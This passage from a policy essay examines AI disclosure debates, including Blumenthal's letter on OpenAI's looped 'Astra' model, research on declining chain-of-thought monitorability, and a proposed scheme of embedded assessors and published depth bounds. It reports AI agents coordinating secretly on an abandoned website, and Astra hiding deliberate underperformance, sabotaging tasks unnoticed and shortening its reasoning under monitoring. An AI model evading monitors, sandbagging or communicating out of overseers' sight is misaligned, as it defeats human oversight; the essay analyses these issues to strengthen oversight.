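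The Q* story doesn't count as misdirection, because officials did almost nothing in response to it. For the same reason, it can't be defended as useful despite its wrong details. The research behind it was real. OpenAI's work on mathematical reasoning led to o1 ten months later, and then to models far beyond grade-school level. An official who ignored the letter and asked OpenAI what its reasoning research could do would have raised an important question early. If any did, the answer hasn't become public.

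### The AES-192 hoax

Within nine hours of The Information's first report on Q*, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted what looked like a leaked OpenAI letter. According to the letter, an OpenAI model had learned to break AES-192, a version of the encryption standard that governments and banks use to protect data. The model could supposedly recover a message from its encrypted form alone.

AES-192 scrambles data with a secret key of 192 binary digits, so there are

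$$2^{192} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{57}$$

possible keys. In 2011 cryptographers published a shortcut that reduces the work to roughly $2^{189.7}$ steps, which is still hopeless. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about $4 \times 10^{31}$ years. A practical break would therefore have been one of the largest discoveries in the history of cryptography.

The letter supported the claim with obscure references, including one to TUNDRA, a student project at the US National Security Agency that Der Spiegel had revealed in 2014. Amateur investigators took these details as a sign of inside knowledge. But anyone could look up TUNDRA in the published documents, and a hoaxer with some technical training had enough time to do so.

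Outsiders could have tested the claim much better by encrypting a secret sentence with a random key, publishing the scrambled version and inviting OpenAI or the leaker to read it than by judging the letter's style. A correct reply would have settled the matter without revealing anything about the method. No such demonstration appeared. The lack of one doesn't prove the letter false, because a genuine leaker might not have had access to the model, but officials had no reason to act on an extraordinary claim without evidence. No government is known to have changed its advice on AES because of the letter.

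If officials had acted on the wrong detail and hurried to replace AES-192, they would have had fewer people to work on the encryption that did need replacing. Governments were already planning to replace the public-key systems that let strangers exchange keys over the internet, because future quantum computers could break those systems. AES is much less exposed to that threat.

The hoax was unusually easy to test. Outsiders can't check most claims about undisclosed methods this way, such as how many times Astra repeats its layers, so a false one could occupy a committee for much longer.

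### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, a cost figure from DeepSeek had a far greater effect on politics than either Q* story, although it was neither a leak nor false. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier in the technical report on its V3 model. The company used 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed that an hour would cost $2 to rent:

$$2.788 \text{ million} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

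This is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek warned in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and all test runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and hardware purchases. At an assumed $30,000 each, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million.

Many readers also mistakenly applied the figure to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further and released it on 20 January. It didn't publish the cost of that extra training, about $294,000, until September.

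On 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, though the shares regained nearly 9% the next day. Investors had taken the $5.6 million figure to mean that American companies wouldn't need most of the chips they planned to buy. The figure looked tiny beside the $60 billion to $65 billion that Meta had announced three days earlier it planned to invest in 2025, mostly in data centres and other equipment.

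Comparing one training run with another is fairer. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU hours on chips similar to DeepSeek's. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, or eleven times DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek did cut costs substantially, but not by a factor of several thousand.

Commentators then cited the figure in the argument over American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Some concluded that the controls had failed, or had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient. Others thought the figure was too low to be true and that DeepSeek must have a hidden stock of smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and had access to around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, many of which China could import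 legally.

DeepSeek's figure supports neither conclusion. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 controls, and the US didn't ban its sale to China until October 2023, so a model trained on H800s shows little about how well the stricter rules work. A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was short of advanced chips rather than money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs and that the controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei's point about making fair comparisons doesn't depend on his motives.

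Officials reacted within days. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off almost all cooperation on AI with China, which Congress didn't pass. A few days later he and Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the incoming commerce secretary to tighten the chip controls. A House science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek in April. The same month, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on the company and asked Nvidia for details of its sales in Asia. The government also began requiring licences for selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rules, but it reversed course that summer.

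The cost figure helped make DeepSeek a political event, but most of these measures didn't depend on it. Hawley and Warren were worried about which chips China could still buy, and several governments that banned the app from official devices were worried about users' data, which DeepSeek openly stored in China. Good evidence supported both concerns. Many people had also wanted to restrict the H20 before they heard of DeepSeek. The misreading clearly confused the public debate and cost some investors a lot of money, but there is little evidence that it produced a bad rule.

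The claims about DeepSeek's training cost are a fairly good example of a wrong detail that pointed to a real problem. Training was getting cheaper, which weakens any policy that relies on keeping chips scarce, and the H800 chip had exposed a gap in the first export controls. Officials who began with an exaggerated idea of how little DeepSeek had spent still ended up asking about chip sales. They could have asked in December, when DeepSeek published both the cost figure and an explanation of what it left out.

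### Blumenthal's letter about Astra

Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Altman on 9 September, eight days after the report on Astra's design. He asked seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. His main concern was the attack on Hugging Face and how much OpenAI had disclosed about it. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate with each other for weeks. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, data from only one week of the operation.

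Five of Blumenthal's seven questions are about these events, the investigators' access to data or the role of OpenAI's safety committee. In the fifth question, he asks why OpenAI released a model it knew was harder to monitor. Only the fourth is about the design. In it, he asks what OpenAI has done to assess whether technical changes, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", will affect oversight and record-keeping.

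Blumenthal's broad claim that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor matches OpenAI's own documents. But he went further, writing that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could hide that it was deliberately underperforming on a test, and it could sometimes sabotage a task without the monitors noticing. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra is more able to evade monitoring when instructed, not that it tries more often.

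OpenAI found the opposite tendency in ordinary work. Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Blumenthal left out these findings. He had firmer support for his statement that Astra showed signs of concealing its thoughts when it knew about a monitor. OpenAI wrote in the system card, quoted by Gizmodo, that a monitor's presence can lead Astra to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

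Blumenthal overstated what OpenAI had admitted, but OpenAI's tests can't rule out what he feared. He could also have questioned the reassuring numbers. Monitors may raise fewer flags because a model has become better at hiding misbehaviour, not because it behaves better. On the day he sent the letter, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

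Blumenthal's account of the design had a weaker basis. The section on data and training in OpenAI's system card doesn't mention recurrent depth. For the warning about technical changes, he cited an X post by Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. By then, Pachocki had published his figure for Astra's depth, and Fortune (2026) had described looping as affecting only part of the model. Mills had reported that OpenAI disputed The Information's story and said that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often but that nobody had intended this. Blumenthal mentioned none of these points. He accused OpenAI of appearing to put performance and profit first, knowing that the changes could harm public safety.

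Blumenthal worded the fourth question itself more carefully, though. He asked whether the changes would affect oversight, a reasonable question even if they would hardly affect it. A company asked about a disputed detail can truthfully deny it without addressing the larger problem. If Blumenthal had asked only about recurrent depth, OpenAI could have replied that it had limited the technique. The fifth question prevents this because OpenAI has to explain why it released a less monitorable model, whatever made it less monitorable.

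### Later evidence on monitorability

Research published since the letter suggests that architecture is only one of several reasons why monitoring is getting harder. The November study that Pachocki helped supervise found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought reveals, in addition to the effects of pretraining and architecture on unwritten reasoning. The researchers expected monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

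They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p_i$ at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Developers were trying to lower perplexity long before anyone worried about looping, because it is one of the most basic measures of progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and greater ability to reason without written steps. It adds that architectural changes, such as the looping reported in Astra, can increase that ability further.

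The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similarly broad conclusion. It reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, AISI found that some models can solve harder problems without showing their work and can leave out parts of their reasoning when told to. AISI's tests included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it less likely that one company's design choice explains the trend, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether its models loop.

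A law against recurrent depth would leave most of the known causes in place, including ordinary improvements in pretraining, which no developer is likely to give up. Looping may still be harmful, and its effect on Astra may have been large.

AI agents can also produce too much activity for people to monitor, even if their chains of thought are perfectly readable. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators found that people couldn't realistically monitor the volume of agent activity without more AI, according to Mills. Axios reported that the investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

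Blumenthal gave most of his attention to these better-supported problems, so his letter doesn't meet the definition of misdirection. It also shows better than Q*, the AES-192 hoax or DeepSeek's cost figure how an uncertain detail can lead officials to a real problem. But he needed the leak only for his fourth question. OpenAI itself disclosed the loss of monitorability on 3 September, and he could have written the fifth question from the system card alone.

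British officials had come to the subject without relying on speculation. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, set out how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It drew on a literature review, AISI's internal analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. AISI could then track the problem in its own tests of unreleased models, whereas Blumenthal had to cite posts on X.

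Little official action on Astra's design seems to have followed. One senator's letter has no legal force, and no widely reported bill or hearing has focused on recurrent depth. Blumenthal used the letter to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent auditing, but he and Hawley had introduced that bill in September 2025, a year before the leak. The senators negotiating a separate safety bill in autumn 2026 were reportedly responding mainly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

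## The case for structured partial disclosure

OpenAI could have given Blumenthal a better source by publishing Astra's design, but then every competitor would have had it too. Structured partial disclosure is meant to avoid this by giving different people different facts. A senator needs to know whether anyone can still oversee the model. The senator has no use for the details of how OpenAI kept the training stable, which a rival's engineer would much rather have.

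### Ball's comparison with company accounts

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI, argued for this approach on X in September 2026, after the report on Astra. He called the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" false and complained that people were settling complex technical questions on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to investors arguing in posts about a listed company's finances when they could read its audited accounts. Ball wanted independent experts to examine architectural decisions at OpenAI and other companies and give the government and the public their candid views. He also wanted legislation to make this arrangement permanent.

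Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, agreed that such audits were "desperately needed". But he said that until auditors have deep access, enough computing power and the time to keep up with new models, there will be "shouting on twitter" instead, and even careful people acting in good faith will sometimes be ill-informed.

September's events support both of them. In response to the alarm, Pachocki published his depth figure, an improvised partial disclosure that OpenAI might never have made otherwise. But the figure came from the company under suspicion and no outsider could check it, a problem that auditors solve for company accounts.

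Ball had proposed something milder a year and a half earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who volunteered, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Ball co-wrote, explains that publication alone isn't enough because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

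A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety work, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). In his September essay, Pachocki also called for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, although the essay doesn't describe Astra's architecture.

### The Smyth Report

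The US government faced a similar problem in 1945, when it had to decide what to reveal about the atomic bomb. On 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released a long technical history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned the history the year before. He expected thousands of scientists to start talking after the war and wanted to limit what they could say. They could discuss anything in the Smyth Report, but in its foreword Groves threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

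Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, followed written rules. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be harmless, which meant that competent scientists already knew it or could work it out once they knew the bomb had worked, that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that about fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The report therefore explained a good deal of nuclear physics but omitted much of the chemistry and metallurgy, as well as implosion, the technique for compressing plutonium.

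The test of whether fifteen scientists could work something out in a year would still be useful for AI methods. Looping would pass, since academic groups had built small looped models before Astra. The changes that keep a very large looped model stable in training probably wouldn't, because a college laboratory couldn't afford the experiments.

The Smyth Report also shows how deleting a published detail can reveal its importance. An early printing mentioned that fission products can "poison" a reactor by absorbing neutrons. The next edition left this out, and Soviet readers who compared the two could infer that the problem was important.

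Groves had powers that no AI company has. He controlled the whole project, and the law let the government imprison people who leaked its secrets. OpenAI can dismiss an employee or sue, but it can't stop Z.ai from publishing a similar design. The Smyth Report also did nothing for oversight, because it came out after the government had built and used the bomb. A disclosure meant to let outsiders object has to come earlier.

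### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security offers a better model for timing. Publishing a software flaw at once would help attackers, but a maker told privately might ignore it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline, but not how to exploit the flaw.

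OpenAI follows a similar practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its policy allows it to publish a flaw if, for example, the maker agrees, there is credible evidence that attackers are already using it, or the maker is unlikely to act. In a companion announcement, OpenAI said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. It kept the right to disclose flaws when that was in the public interest.

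The deadline works because the finder doesn't need the maker's permission to publish. But a developer invents and controls its undisclosed AI method, so an outside assessor learns about it only by accepting the developer's terms and can't credibly threaten to publish. A flaw also usually has a fix, and the details do little harm once it's in place. If a model's architecture makes it harder to monitor, no patch will change that, and the details stay useful to competitors for as long as the architecture is useful.

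### GPT-2's staged release

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it used the time between releases to look for misuse and to work with universities that studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

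In August, without waiting for OpenAI, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published most of the recipe, so its lead lasted only until somebody was willing to pay for the training. For a model like Astra, it is best to disclose how the design affects oversight, which outsiders need to know, and withhold the recipe, which would help rivals most.

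The delay still had some value because it gave researchers a few months with the smaller versions and showed that a developer could publish in stages. But OpenAI alone set the schedule and decided what evidence would change it.

### Disclosure rules in late 2026

Several laws and voluntary policies now require developers to disclose some information about a new model, but none would have required Astra's developer to tell the public that the model loops.

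The system card came closest to what outsiders needed. It reported, for instance, that when OpenAI instructed models to control what they wrote in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. This is useful information about oversight and reveals nothing about the architecture, but readers can't tell from it whether looping contributed to the difference.

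European rules go further, but the disclosure is confidential. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. According to TNW, the report is due by the time a model reaches the market. It covers tests, safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators, and must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. TNW also reports that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops writing out its reasoning, so the samples alone wouldn't show how much of that reasoning an overseer could no longer see.

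However, the Code also calls for a high-level description of the model's architecture and how it differs from the company's earlier models. Another clause, on changes that could affect risks across the industry, calls for a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities, and for information about whether safeguards still work. Its example is a chain of thought that is less legible to people. The drafters published this clause in July 2025, more than a year before Astra, and it fits the case closely. OpenAI could argue that looping was ten years old or that a limited use of it made no material difference, but the general description of the architecture should still have mentioned it.

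A company that gives the AI Office an interim report has up to 15 more working days to submit the full one. If OpenAI put Astra on the European market on 3 September, officials should have had the full report by 24 September. The officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public can't see whether the report described the loop.

American state laws require developers to publish more, but in less detail. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to disclose the architecture. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.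 It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, with similar rules on publication and redaction, but the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules and has separate sections on model reports and outside experts.

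OpenAI added a voluntary policy after it confirmed that its agents had written the posts on the abandoned German website. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a website full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out what the company would report and how, and came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Because these reports are about what models did, the policy wouldn't have covered Astra's loop, which was a design that might make future misbehaviour harder to detect rather than an incident.

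| Source of disclosure | Recipient | Date for Astra | Would it reveal the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | everyone | 3 September | no |
| EU Model Report | EU AI Office | 3 to 24 September | yes, in outline |
| California's SB 53 | everyone | 3 September | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | everyone | not yet in force | no |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | everyone | from 16 September | no |
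| Assessors inside OpenAI | four organisations | from mid-November | only if their agreed scope covers it |

The Information published its article on 1 September, before any of these dates, so the AI Office may have learned of the design from the press.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest arrangement puts outsiders on a company's premises. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

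On 12 September, Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI, but the pilot that followed was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company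 was backing away from the pledge.

The scopes differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The second question would be hard to answer properly without knowing how much a model can work out between tokens, so Apollo has a good reason to ask about looping. Goodfire specialises in studying models' internal workings, and its staff would almost certainly notice that some of Astra's layers repeat if they examined the model.

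Apollo also obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and it soon used them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that the team might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An assessor barred from disclosing such limits might have published a reassuring but largely meaningless report.

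### When silence counts as bad news

Companies might disclose all this without any rules, according to an old argument in economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can publish its true score at no cost. If customers assume that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the very worst companies have nothing to gain by publishing.

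The result depends on disclosure being free. Robert Verrecchia added a cost in 1983, such as the loss of a trade secret. Let that cost be $d$, measured in the same points as the score. If all companies below some score $t$ stay silent, customers will value a silent company at the average of that group, $t/2$. A company that scores exactly $t$ does equally well either way, so

$$t - d = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t = 2d$$

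If publishing costs 20 points, every company below 40 keeps quiet. If it costs 50 or more, they all do, and silence reveals nothing.

Silence is even harder to interpret when outsiders don't know how much a company would lose by disclosing. Suppose half of the companies have secrets too valuable to publish, the other half could publish without losing anything, and customers can't tell which are which. The average score of a silent company is then about 41, only nine points below the average for all companies. Any company that scores less than 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one with a legitimate reason.

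AI companies are in roughly this position. OpenAI could have kept quiet about looping because the design was alarming, because it was valuable, or out of habit. Many critics assumed the worst, though they couldn't know the reason. People also tend to be too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players who received no information often underestimated how bad the hidden number probably was.

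Partial disclosure can help here because companies lose less from it than from full disclosure. A company that would lose 20 points by publishing its design might lose only two by publishing a monitorability score. When $d$ is 2, only companies that score below 4 stay silent, and outsiders can again treat silence as a warning. Governments can also require partial disclosure. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, favour more detailed corporate disclosures about AI risk, which investors already know how to use.

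### A scheme for a new architecture

The hypothetical model from earlier has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, for 180 layer steps per token. Its developer wants to reassure outsiders that people can still oversee the model, without telling competitors how to build it.

Before the main training run, the developer would show the design to assessors on its own premises, under a confidentiality agreement. The assessors would learn which layers repeat, how many passes the model will use, how many it could use, and what its cache carries from one token to the next. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* calls this kind of work a training design audit and lists it separately from tests of a finished model's behaviour. This is the only stage at which the developer could still change the architecture cheaply if an assessor objected.

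At release, the developer would publish the model's monitorability scores and an upper bound on its unreadable computation, for example "at most 200 layer steps per token". The assessors would confirm both. The developer would also promise to make an announcement before exceeding the bound. It would keep the recipe secret, including the training data, the settings, and whatever stops the signal from growing between passes.

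The published limit should be a round number somewhat above the true figure. By the earlier formula, running $k$ of 100 layers $r$ times takes $100 + k(r-1)$ layer steps. Suppose a rival knows that there are 100 layers. If the developer publishes the exact figure of 180, then $k(r-1)$ must equal 80, and only ten combinations of $k$ and $r$ fit. If the developer publishes a limit of 200, then $k(r-1)$ can be anything up to 100, and 482 looped designs fit. An ordinary model with up to 200 separate layers would also satisfy the limit, so a rival couldn't tell that the model loops.

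Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a rough bound of this kind. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the day after the leak, quotes three open questions from Ryan Greenblatt: whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, whether Astra's ability to reason without written steps jumped above the trend, and whether the new architecture would make it natural to add far more depth next time.

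The scheme would address all three questions. Assessors could increase the number of passes themselves and check whether the model improved. Published scores would show a jump, as they did for Astra. To answer the third question, assessors would have to make a judgement about future designs, which they could do only if they had seen this one.

A bound on depth may be too high to help. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher quoted in the post, consulted experts on circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what a computation of limited depth can do. They told him that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". Another researcher's definition of a model that relies mainly on text is far looser, allowing up to 100,000 operations in a row without any text. GPT-3's design would have to loop about 250 times to reach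 that limit.

A rough calculation supports Irving's caution. The same post cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that a model could do without written reasoning. If that held at every size, the task length $h$ would grow with depth $D$ as

$$h \propto D^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx D^{2.6}$$

and a model twice as deep could manage tasks about six times as long. The post warns that the experiments had several confounding factors, and that repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Still, "within a factor of two" could conceal a large change in what a model can do unobserved.

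The monitorability scores are therefore the more important half of the disclosure, and developers already have a way to measure them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test. The first changes the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the chain of thought reveals that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, and the third checks whether it reveals some property of the result, such as a deliberate flaw. The score is essentially the share of bad cases that a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in April, so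 other companies could report the same number.

The developer could publish the design itself after a fixed period, or as soon as a competitor published something equivalent. For Astra, the publication date might have been 23 November, when Z.ai described how GLM-5.4 loops. After that, keeping the basic design secret gave OpenAI little protection.

### Objections to the scheme

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI would probably object that even a bound is a hint. After the Astra leak, he argued that any public disclosure of how a leading model works helps to spread its capabilities, and that only an "extraordinary" public interest should justify it. A bound that suddenly doubled from one model to the next would attract attention, as the silence of American physicists attracted Flerov's. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing a bound for every model, looped or not, and by choosing from a few wide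 bands, as they already do for training data in Europe. Some risk would remain, but a rival who learns that a model became deeper still has to find out how, and can already infer something similar from the monitorability scores OpenAI publishes.

Sharing the design with assessors also creates more people who could leak it. Suppose that 300 employees know the design and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

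$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

Twenty equally careful assessors would raise it to about 27%. The larger danger is a government office that collects every company's designs in one place, because a spy would need to break in only once. Keeping the documents on the developer's premises avoids this, and OpenAI's protocol for its assessors already provides for a secure on-site environment. Clear rules might even prevent some leaks, since a worried employee would have someone outside the company to talk to. The rules would also protect employees from disputes like the one between Korbak and OpenAI over what he could tell METR.

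Companies also prefer to disclose what flatters them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI changed several of Astra's published test results after the launch, and that some of the new numbers were better. There can be innocent reasons for such changes, but readers can't judge them if the company chooses both the tests and the timing. Under a fixed scheme, the developer would have to report results from the same tests for every model, including bad results, and explain any correction. Assessors would need to keep some tests private, because the questions in public tests can end up in a later model's training data.

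OpenAI sometimes discloses bad news. It published Astra's loss of monitorability although no American law clearly required it to. In November, according to Mowshowitz, it also released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Outsiders can use that data to study one suspected cause of the loss without learning how OpenAI trains its models.

Redaction is harder to deal with, because the fact a company most wants to remove may be the one readers need. If an assessor concluded that Astra could be monitored safely only at its current number of passes, OpenAI could reasonably call that number a trade secret. A reader who saw the conclusion without the condition would be badly misled. California's requirement to describe each redaction helps a little. It would help more if assessors could state whether the missing passage would change a reader's conclusion, and if companies could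 remove numbers but not warnings. The assessor could then write that the finding no longer holds if OpenAI increases the number of passes, without revealing the current number.

Finally, outsiders may not believe what a company discloses, and they have some reason for doubt even when a capable assessor takes part. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version before release, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

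Distrust is greater still between countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about advanced AI could help prevent an arms race. As a simple, partial measure, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its design document at release. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents. Anyone who received the document later could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered the text. This would keep a company from changing the document unnoticed, but the original could still be false.

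Ball's comparison with company accounts offers limited reassurance on this point. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Auditors also work to detailed standards and have a legal right to see the books. The assessors inside OpenAI have neither advantage. They work there at the company's invitation, which it can decline to renew.
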